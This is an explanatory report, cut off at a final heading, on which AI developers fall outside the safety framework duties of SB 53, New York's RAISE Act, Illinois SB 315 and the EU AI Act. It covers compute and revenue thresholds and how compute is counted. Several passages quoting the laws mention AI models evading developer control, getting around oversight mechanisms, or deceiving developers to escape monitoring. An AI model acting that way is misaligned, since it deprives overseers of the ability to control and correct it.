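# Which AI developers fall outside mandatory safety framework rules: compute, revenue and designation thresholds

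## Safety framework duties and the thresholds that limit them

A frontier safety framework is a document setting out how an AI developer assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risks from its most capable models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require some developers to write one, or at least to do the work that a framework describes. Each law applies only to a small group, defined by measures such as the computation used to train a model or the company's revenue, and the EU can also add models by official decision. For other developers, publishing a framework is voluntary.

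### What a framework contains

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the most influential legal definition of catastrophic risk, because New York and Illinois copied most of it. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines the term narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination or privacy violations, which other laws address.

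SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address. In the central ones, the developer defines the capabilities at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses whether the model has them, applies mitigations based on the result, and reviews these steps before deploying the model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics support this process: outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training), the response to safety incidents, internal governance, national and international standards, and updates to the framework. The tenth topic is the risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

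SB 53 leaves the substance of a safety framework to the developer. It sets no maximum level of risk and no test that a model must pass. Unlike with a voluntary framework, the developer must comply with what it has published, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group.

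Leading developers wrote safety frameworks before anyone required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature described frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily. It said it was legislating because some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The law made frameworks compulsory for a defined group of developers, but defining that group is difficult.

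### Thresholds and their four families

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the result of a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and subjects those who exceed the value to more regulatory scrutiny. American law has many such thresholds. For example, a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from some record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion in assets. Here, "coverage threshold" means a rule of this kind that determines which developers must write a safety framework. The term distinguishes these rules from the thresholds within frameworks, which are the capability levels at which a developer promises to act.

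Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities that an AI threshold could use into four families. The first is properties of the developer, such as its head count or revenue. US workplace-safety rules use head count when they partly exempt firms with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. The second is cost, meaning the resources that go into building a model, such as training compute or the money spent on it. The third is properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of how well it finds software vulnerabilities. The legal limit on lead in children's products is comparable, since inspectors check the products in a laboratory. The fourth is impact, such as the number of commercial users. The EU's Digital Services Act uses an impact threshold when it places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

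Most AI laws so far set their thresholds by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The threshold in American law is 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

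Rules use training compute largely for practical reasons, even though the concern is what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the possible threshold quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but learns a model's test results only after building it and its impact only after releasing it. An obligation meant to shape how a company trains a model cannot depend on a number that is available only after deployment. It also matters whether everyone agrees on how to measure the quantity and whether an outsider can check it. If companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not, and their report cites an earlier New York AI law as a warning of this. The drawback is that the quantities a regulator can measure early tend to be the least closely related to the risk.

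The report recommended starting from the purpose of the law and choosing a measure that fits it. It advised against using training compute alone, and suggested that compute might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. It also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were small by some conventional measures, including head count. The report accepted that a revenue or head-count test may be appropriate where the purpose is to shield start-ups.

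According to its findings, SB 53 is intended to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This wording assumes that smaller companies are behind. A later finding acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### From the 2023 executive order to Illinois

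President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy, requiring developers to report to the federal government on models that used more than that number of training operations. No model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary that finds no strong technical basis for the figure. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

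The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on the developer. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

California's first attempt at such rules, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Its test for coverage included a training cost of $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and on September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill without the audit or shutdown requirements. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only large frontier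 developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, must have a safety framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had a floor of $100 million in compute costs and also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one. An amendment removed both features and substituted California's definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026. Illinois adopted the same definitions in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Illinois also revived the idea of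 a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party.

| Law | Who must meet the duty | Start date | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP (a rebuttable presumption), or of models that the European Commission designates | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | Records of risk assessment and mitigation; a safety and security framework for companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice |
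| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 | Frontier AI framework |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests, for models with a link to New York | January 1, 2027 | Frontier AI framework; disclosure statement on ownership and contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tests | January 1, 2027 for the act and its disclosure statement; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | Frontier AI framework; disclosure statement; annual audit report |

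In December 2026, only the California and EU duties are in force. Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a de facto national standard. The patchwork view has some support in the rules on audits and reporting deadlines. For example, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. On coverage, the national standard view is clearly right, because all three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds. A developer that falls below either threshold and so escapes the framework duty in California also escapes it in New York and Illinois.

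Congress could still displace all three. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would also override state AI laws but give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

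### Four ways to be outside

A developer is not a frontier developer in any of the three states if none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations of compute, however capable the models are and however rich the company is. It therefore has no framework-related duty under those states' laws, although the EU's lower compute threshold may still cover it.

A company above the compute threshold with revenue of $500 million or less is still a partly covered developer. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report with facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework or summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk.

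A third reason is geography. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The disclosure duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar limit. SB 53's definitions contain no such condition, but California would presumably still need some connection to a foreign company to enforce the law against it. These limits matter little for a developer that offers its model across the United States, but more for one that trains abroad and has no American customers. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, regardless of where those models run.

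Finally, a developer may have no model yet at the stage that the law regulates. Under SB 53, that stage begins when the developer starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A company that has raised billions of dollars and bought its chips, but has not started such a run, is not covered. Once it starts, it is a frontier developer, but it owes a transparency report only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than evaluation by outside testers. A laboratory that trains a very large model and keeps it for its own research may therefore never owe that report. The framework duty does not depend on release, but it applies only if the laboratory and its affiliates meet the revenue threshold.

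These reasons can overlap, and addressing one may not address another. A new company with no sales and no training run under way would still fall outside the rules if California abolished its revenue test. Lowering the revenue threshold would also not bring in a company that builds a strong model with 10^25 operations.

The thresholds work as their drafters intended if the companies they exclude are far behind the leaders. The doubtful cases are well-funded new companies, research laboratories with little revenue, and fast followers, which come close to the leaders' capabilities within months and often with much less compute. Some developers have published no safety framework, which is called non-adoption here. The lack of a legal duty cannot fully explain non-adoption, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks before any law required them to. The questions are whether the rules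 miss developers that are approaching the frontier and, if they do, whether that is why those developers have no framework.

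## Training compute as the test of a frontier model

A legal compute threshold needs a rule on which operations to count, because developers build a modern model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large data set. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers also use compute to run trial experiments, test the model and produce artificial training data. American and European rules differ on which of these computations count.

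### What SB 53 counts

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", in the text that AGORA reproduces. Because the law includes integer operations, a developer cannot argue that they do not count.

The total is cumulative and includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage alone exceeds the threshold. A model can also become a frontier model after its release if the developer keeps training it.

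The act does not define what makes a modification material. It also does not mention the compute used to generate artificial training data, run abandoned experiments or run the finished model for customers. Running a model for customers is clearly not training, but a developer that generates data solely to train on it could plausibly argue that this compute counts as training or that it does not.

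SB 53 counts intended computation as well as past use, so a company cannot wait until a training run crosses the threshold to start complying. This suits an industry that plans large runs months ahead, but only the developer knows for certain what it intends. A company that plans to use 9 × 10^25 operations and later decides to extend the run past 10^26 would come under the law from that decision. It is less clear what happens to a company that aims for 2 × 10^26 and gives up at 5 × 10^25, because SB 53 has no rule for when a company stops being a frontier developer.

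### What the EU counts

The EU explains in more detail what counts towards its 10^25 threshold. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles, includes the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

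Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used only to evaluate the model, such as safety tests, and experiments run only to inform its staff. It can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from, and auxiliary models such as those that grade attempts in reinforcement learning.

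*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, favours a narrower test. It would count a computation only if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces inputs that depend on the model's current state. Computation used to generate ordinary synthetic data would not count, because another developer could reuse the data. The study concedes that recital 111 suggests a broader test.

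Counting the compute used to generate training data can greatly increase the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each training move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Their test does include generating these moves, which depended on what the system had learned so far. Reinforcement learning for language models also involves generating many attempts, and developers are devoting more compute to it. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, whereas the stages after pretraining made up roughly 20% of the total for DeepSeek's R1.

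| Computation | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Training a parent model that a smaller model learns from | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Exploratory experiments | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Tests of the model | Not mentioned | Does not count |
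| Margin of error in the estimate | Not mentioned | 30% |

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers have to estimate the total, and Erben and colleagues describe two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. That share is usually 20% to 60% in language-model training, because chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak, a cluster of that size would reach 10^25 operations in about 18 days and 10^26 in about 177. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, the size that xAI's Memphis site reached in July 2024, would reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

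The parameter-based method requires no information about chips. Its formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that developers divide text into. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

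Training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10^11 operations per token, so the model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 17 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 167 trillion. Developers have shown that they can train on dozens of trillions of tokens, according to Erben and colleagues. A model of this size can therefore cross the EU threshold in an ordinary pretraining run, but would need an exceptionally long one to cross the American threshold. A model with a trillion active parameters would cross 10^26 at about 17 trillion tokens.

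N counts only active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process a given token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion of them for each token, N is 100 billion. The smaller figure is accurate because the model performs fewer operations than if it used all its parameters.

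The formula omits some of the computation needed to process long texts, but this rarely makes much difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well. Attempts that the model generates but never trains on still use about two operations per active parameter for each token, and the developer has to add these operations separately if the law counts them.

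Across 23 pairs of estimates, the parameter-based and hardware-based methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Suppose a developer's parameter-based estimate is 9 × 10^25 and its hardware-based estimate is 1.4 times that, or 1.26 × 10^26. Only the hardware-based estimate would make it a frontier developer under SB 53, which does not specify a method. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean, about 1.06 × 10^26 in this example. The Commission accepts any method, provided the developer judges its estimate accurate to within 30%.

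This uncertainty is short-lived for the leading developers. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips. At that pace, a developer's training compute outgrows a 1.4-fold error in under three months. The uncertainty matters more for a company that stays close to the threshold for years.

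### Training further on someone else's model

Many companies start from a model whose weights another company has published, rather than training one from scratch. Suppose company A publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and company B spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but SB 53 does not make clear whether B is now a frontier developer.

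B's product appears to be a frontier model under the act's definition. The compute count includes the original training run, regardless of who carried it out, and the phrase "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" limits only the later modifications. But the definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification, and B itself supplied less than a fifth of the total.

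On a broad reading, B takes on A's operations, because the definition of the developer refers back to the definition of the model. A bank with billions in revenue that fine-tuned a published model of 2 × 10^26 operations for its own staff could then become a large frontier developer and have to write a framework on catastrophic risk. A narrow reading counts only the computation that each company performs or pays for. This seems the better reading, because it gives the words "the person has used" some purpose and fits the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. But it would leave B's frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it, because A's model and B's own computation were each below the threshold. New York and Illinois have the same problem because they adopted California's definitions.

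Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. B's 2 × 10^25 is 22% of A's total, so B does not become a provider. If B had used more than 3 × 10^25, it would have become one, and it would normally owe the full set of systemic-risk duties because A's model is above the EU's compute threshold. If B cannot find out or estimate A's total, the cutoff is instead a third of 10^25 for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

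The Commission chose a relative rule because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computation on a larger model, so developers modifying large and small models would face different treatment under a fixed number. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were big enough to meet the test.

This rule can also leave a model without a responsible provider. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is below the EU's threshold. If another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the modifier has no obligations because it added only 31% of the original compute, less than the required third. The same can happen whenever the original training took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The EU can address such cases because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission can designate individual models. SB 53 doesn't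 give California the power to designate models.

It is similarly unclear how to count compute when a developer combines models. If ten models trained with 10^25 operations each are joined into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be 10^26 or 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, because joining models tends to draw on existing abilities without creating new ones. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission instead tells developers to count the compute used to produce all the weights they combine.

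### South Korea's added conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also relies on cumulative training compute. Operators of AI systems above a threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the American states. Broadly, these duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a wide and serious risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

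These conditions let the government excuse a large model that is outdated or harmless, but they do not bring in a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They also require a judgement about risk, so a developer can no longer tell from arithmetic alone whether the duties apply.

### How many models exceed each line

Epoch AI's list of large models, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. They come from 12 developers, including Aramco, Huawei and Mistral as well as the best-known American companies. Epoch thinks another 22 models are likely below 10^25 but cannot rule out that they reach it. Only two models have a numerical estimate above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 figure is speculative, and Epoch's plausible range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so outsiders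 do not know whether the model exceeds California's 10^26 threshold.

The number in December 2026 must be higher, because developers have released several generations of models since then. Two forecasts from spring 2025 indicate how much higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from investment in the largest training run. Epoch's ranges span a conservative and an aggressive scenario, while Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals.

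| Source and date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 with numerical estimates |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | No figure | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | No figure | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts are compatible. If the count grows steadily between Epoch's two central figures, about 120 models would be above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That database misses many less prominent models, so the forecasts are probably too low, especially for the EU's threshold as it falls further behind the frontier. But some of the models they count will never be on sale in Europe or the United States.

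Both forecasts count models, whereas the laws impose duties on developers. Epoch's list has nearly three models per developer. If that ratio held, Kumar and Manning's 81 models would come from about 30 companies, before any revenue test removed some of them. A compute threshold alone would therefore cover more than a handful of large laboratories. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The idea of a moving threshold has influenced proposals to redraw the existing ones.

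### The case for compute

The main advantage of using compute is still that developers can estimate it before training. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer settles on a rough design one to three months before training, and has its chips and final configuration in place between a few days and two weeks before. That leaves some time to plan tests and security for the weights before the model exists.

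Compute also roughly predicts capability. In a comparison of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, models with more training compute were consistently better at predicting text. The link is weaker for particular tasks, where a developer's choice of methods after pretraining can matter more. Still, no other quantity available before training predicts capability better.

Another advantage of a compute threshold is that it spares most small firms without a separate test of their size, because training compute is expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly three times as much. A company that can spend that on one training run can also afford to write a safety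 framework.

Outsiders can in principle check a developer's compute figures, because training at this scale needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long. A regulator could compare those records with the developer's figures, or ask for both types of estimate and investigate any large difference. In practice little of this happens. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of verifying them. A European regulator would also need help from other countries, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

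A regulator that can demand a developer's records can verify training compute, but a journalist or rival relying on public information often can't. Only nine of the 33 estimates on Epoch's list are of high precision. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the average error was a factor of 2.2, so a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 could easily be on either side of 10^26.

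### Where compute misjudges capability

Better algorithms are the most general problem. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so capabilities that once took 10^26 operations will later take fewer. A fixed threshold then excludes increasingly capable models. It also keeps covering old ones. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, is still over the EU's threshold although newer models have long surpassed it. Leading developers have tended to use their efficiency gains for even larger training runs, which keeps them above the threshold, so it mainly misses the developers behind them, including fast followers.

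A large total does not guarantee a better model either. Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs, weakens the link between training compute and capability even more. A "student" model with 20 billion active parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If its teacher took 3 × 10^26, the student may acquire many of the teacher's skills with 0.4% of the compute. The EU would add the compute used to generate the teacher's answers if they were private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would be no more accurate, because even a weak student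 would then appear to be at the frontier. Nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's training ends up in its student.

Synthetic data causes a similar error even when the two models are unrelated. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic examples raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, while adding only about 2% to its training compute. Under the EU's rules, the total also depends on where the data came from. Two developers could train identical models on identical data and report different figures because one generated the data privately and the other downloaded it from a public source. The Commission has a practical reason for this distinction, since public synthetic data may be impossible to tell from human writing, but the different figures would not reflect a difference in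 risk.

None of these thresholds counts inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, which often improves the result. By the same arithmetic as before, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer run may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough inference compute. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows how much training compute could understate a model's capability.

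Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept all this but argue, as the California report did, that compute works best as a first filter, followed by a closer review. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, because the review can exempt them. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, which are never reviewed unless a regulator has another way to find them.

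The reply therefore works better for the EU than for the American states. In the EU, a developer above the compute threshold can rebut the presumption that its model is covered, and officials can designate a model below the threshold. SB 53's second stage is a revenue test, which can only remove developers, and no official can add one whose model is below 10^26 operations. Covering such a developer would require changing the law. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can act on its recommendations. The department must aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, and these criteria favour keeping compute over switching to test results.

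## Revenue as the test of a large developer

A developer above the American compute threshold must have a safety framework only if it is also large, meaning that it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is much less closely related than training compute to what a model can do, and the legislature chose it to measure what a company can afford.

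### The terms of the test

SB 53 does not define gross revenue. In ordinary accounting, revenue is what a company earns from its customers, and "gross" means before costs, so a developer that loses billions a year can still count as a large developer. Money from investors and loans is not revenue, so a company can raise $3 billion, spend it on chips and training, and have no revenue. American non-profits, however, normally report donations as revenue, so a laboratory that lived on $600 million a year in donations might count as large.

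The test counts revenue from the whole business, including parts unrelated to AI. A car maker that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would count as a large developer because of its car sales. The act does not explain how to count sales through a partner. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $150 million. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it records the full price and $450 million if it records only its share. Under accounting rules, the correct figure depends on the details of the contract, so two developers with the same customers and prices could be on different sides of the threshold.

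The text that AGORA reproduces defines an affiliate as any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with 50 staff and no sales therefore meets the revenue test if its parent company had $50 billion in revenue. If one investor controls both an airline and an AI laboratory, the airline's revenue also counts toward the laboratory's total.

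Investment without control does not add the investor's revenue to the developer's. If the $50 billion company instead owns 30% of an independent start-up, only the start-up's own revenue counts, however much money and computing power the company has supplied. But the act does not define control. Federal securities rules, which define an affiliate in nearly the same way, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. If a court borrowed that definition, a 30% shareholder would be an affiliate if it had the right to appoint most of the board, but not if it had only an ordinary minority vote. A start-up that depends on one investor for its chips, cash and customers would be harder to classify.

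The preceding calendar year runs from January to December, whatever financial year the company uses. Annualised revenue, which technology companies often quote and which multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve, has no legal effect. A developer's status therefore normally changes only on January 1. A takeover is probably an exception. If a large group buys a start-up in June, the start-up gains new affiliates at once, and the natural reading is that their revenue from the previous year then counts. A developer can also lose its large status. One that earns $510 million in 2026 and $490 million in 2027 is large in 2027 but not in 2028, even if it has just trained its strongest model.

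### What each tier owes

SB 53 gives partly covered developers, those above the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, a shorter list of duties.

| Duty under SB 53 | Partly covered developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
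| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about following the framework | No | Yes |
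| Not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The duties that apply to both tiers are weaker for a company without a framework. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, but only a large developer has to describe how it identifies incidents. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death after the developer loses control of a model. A company that doesn't monitor its model is unlikely to discover the fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

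The whistleblower rules have a similar weakness. They protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If nobody at a start-up has that role, the rules protect no one there, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

The civil penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General can sue them for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident or breaking their own framework. A partly covered developer faces no penalty under the section if it skips its transparency report, hides an incident or lies about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower rules are easier to enforce, because an employee of any frontier developer can seek an injunction and recover legal fees. The Attorney General might also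 sue a partly covered developer under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other statutes. SB 53 does not mention such suits, and a court might hold that the act's own penalties are the only ones available.

New York and Illinois also limit their main penalties to large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's act has no whistleblower rules. A partly covered developer there therefore has duties with almost nothing to enforce them.

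### How the threshold reached $500 million

In early July 2025, the bill that became SB 53 applied to every developer above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes an amendment that added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue. The aim was to "not place undue burdens on smaller startups". A transparency proposal by Anthropic had included the same figure nine days before the hearing.

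The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the California report's doubts about compute thresholds. This is odd, because a revenue test can only remove developers from the rules' scope. The same amendments deleted a finding that the 10^26 threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that finding was correct, small companies had little need of a revenue test to protect them.

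The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), was for a hearing on September 11. It lists the next round of changes and explains them as a response to the bill's opponents. The changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold, so even a large developer's framework need not cover its smaller models.

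Some changes widened the bill. The July wording counted only the developer's own revenue, so a laboratory could have avoided being classed as a large developer if its parent company sold its products. The final wording also counts affiliates' revenue. Developers between the two thresholds would have had no duties under the July amendments, but the final version gives them the lighter set. This second change may explain the gap in the penalties. In July the bill regulated only large developers, so a penalty clause that named them covered everyone with a duty. The September version gave duties to a second group but did not add that group to the clause.

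The July bill would also have let the Attorney General redefine a large developer by regulation from 2027. The final act replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature. The Attorney General's definition could have covered only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier, and covering anyone else would have required new legislation. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors is arguably well resourced, so a regulation might have covered it. The department also aims for a definition that fits "well-resourced frontier developers", but revenue is a poor way to identify them when a company relies on investment.

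### The New York and Illinois tests

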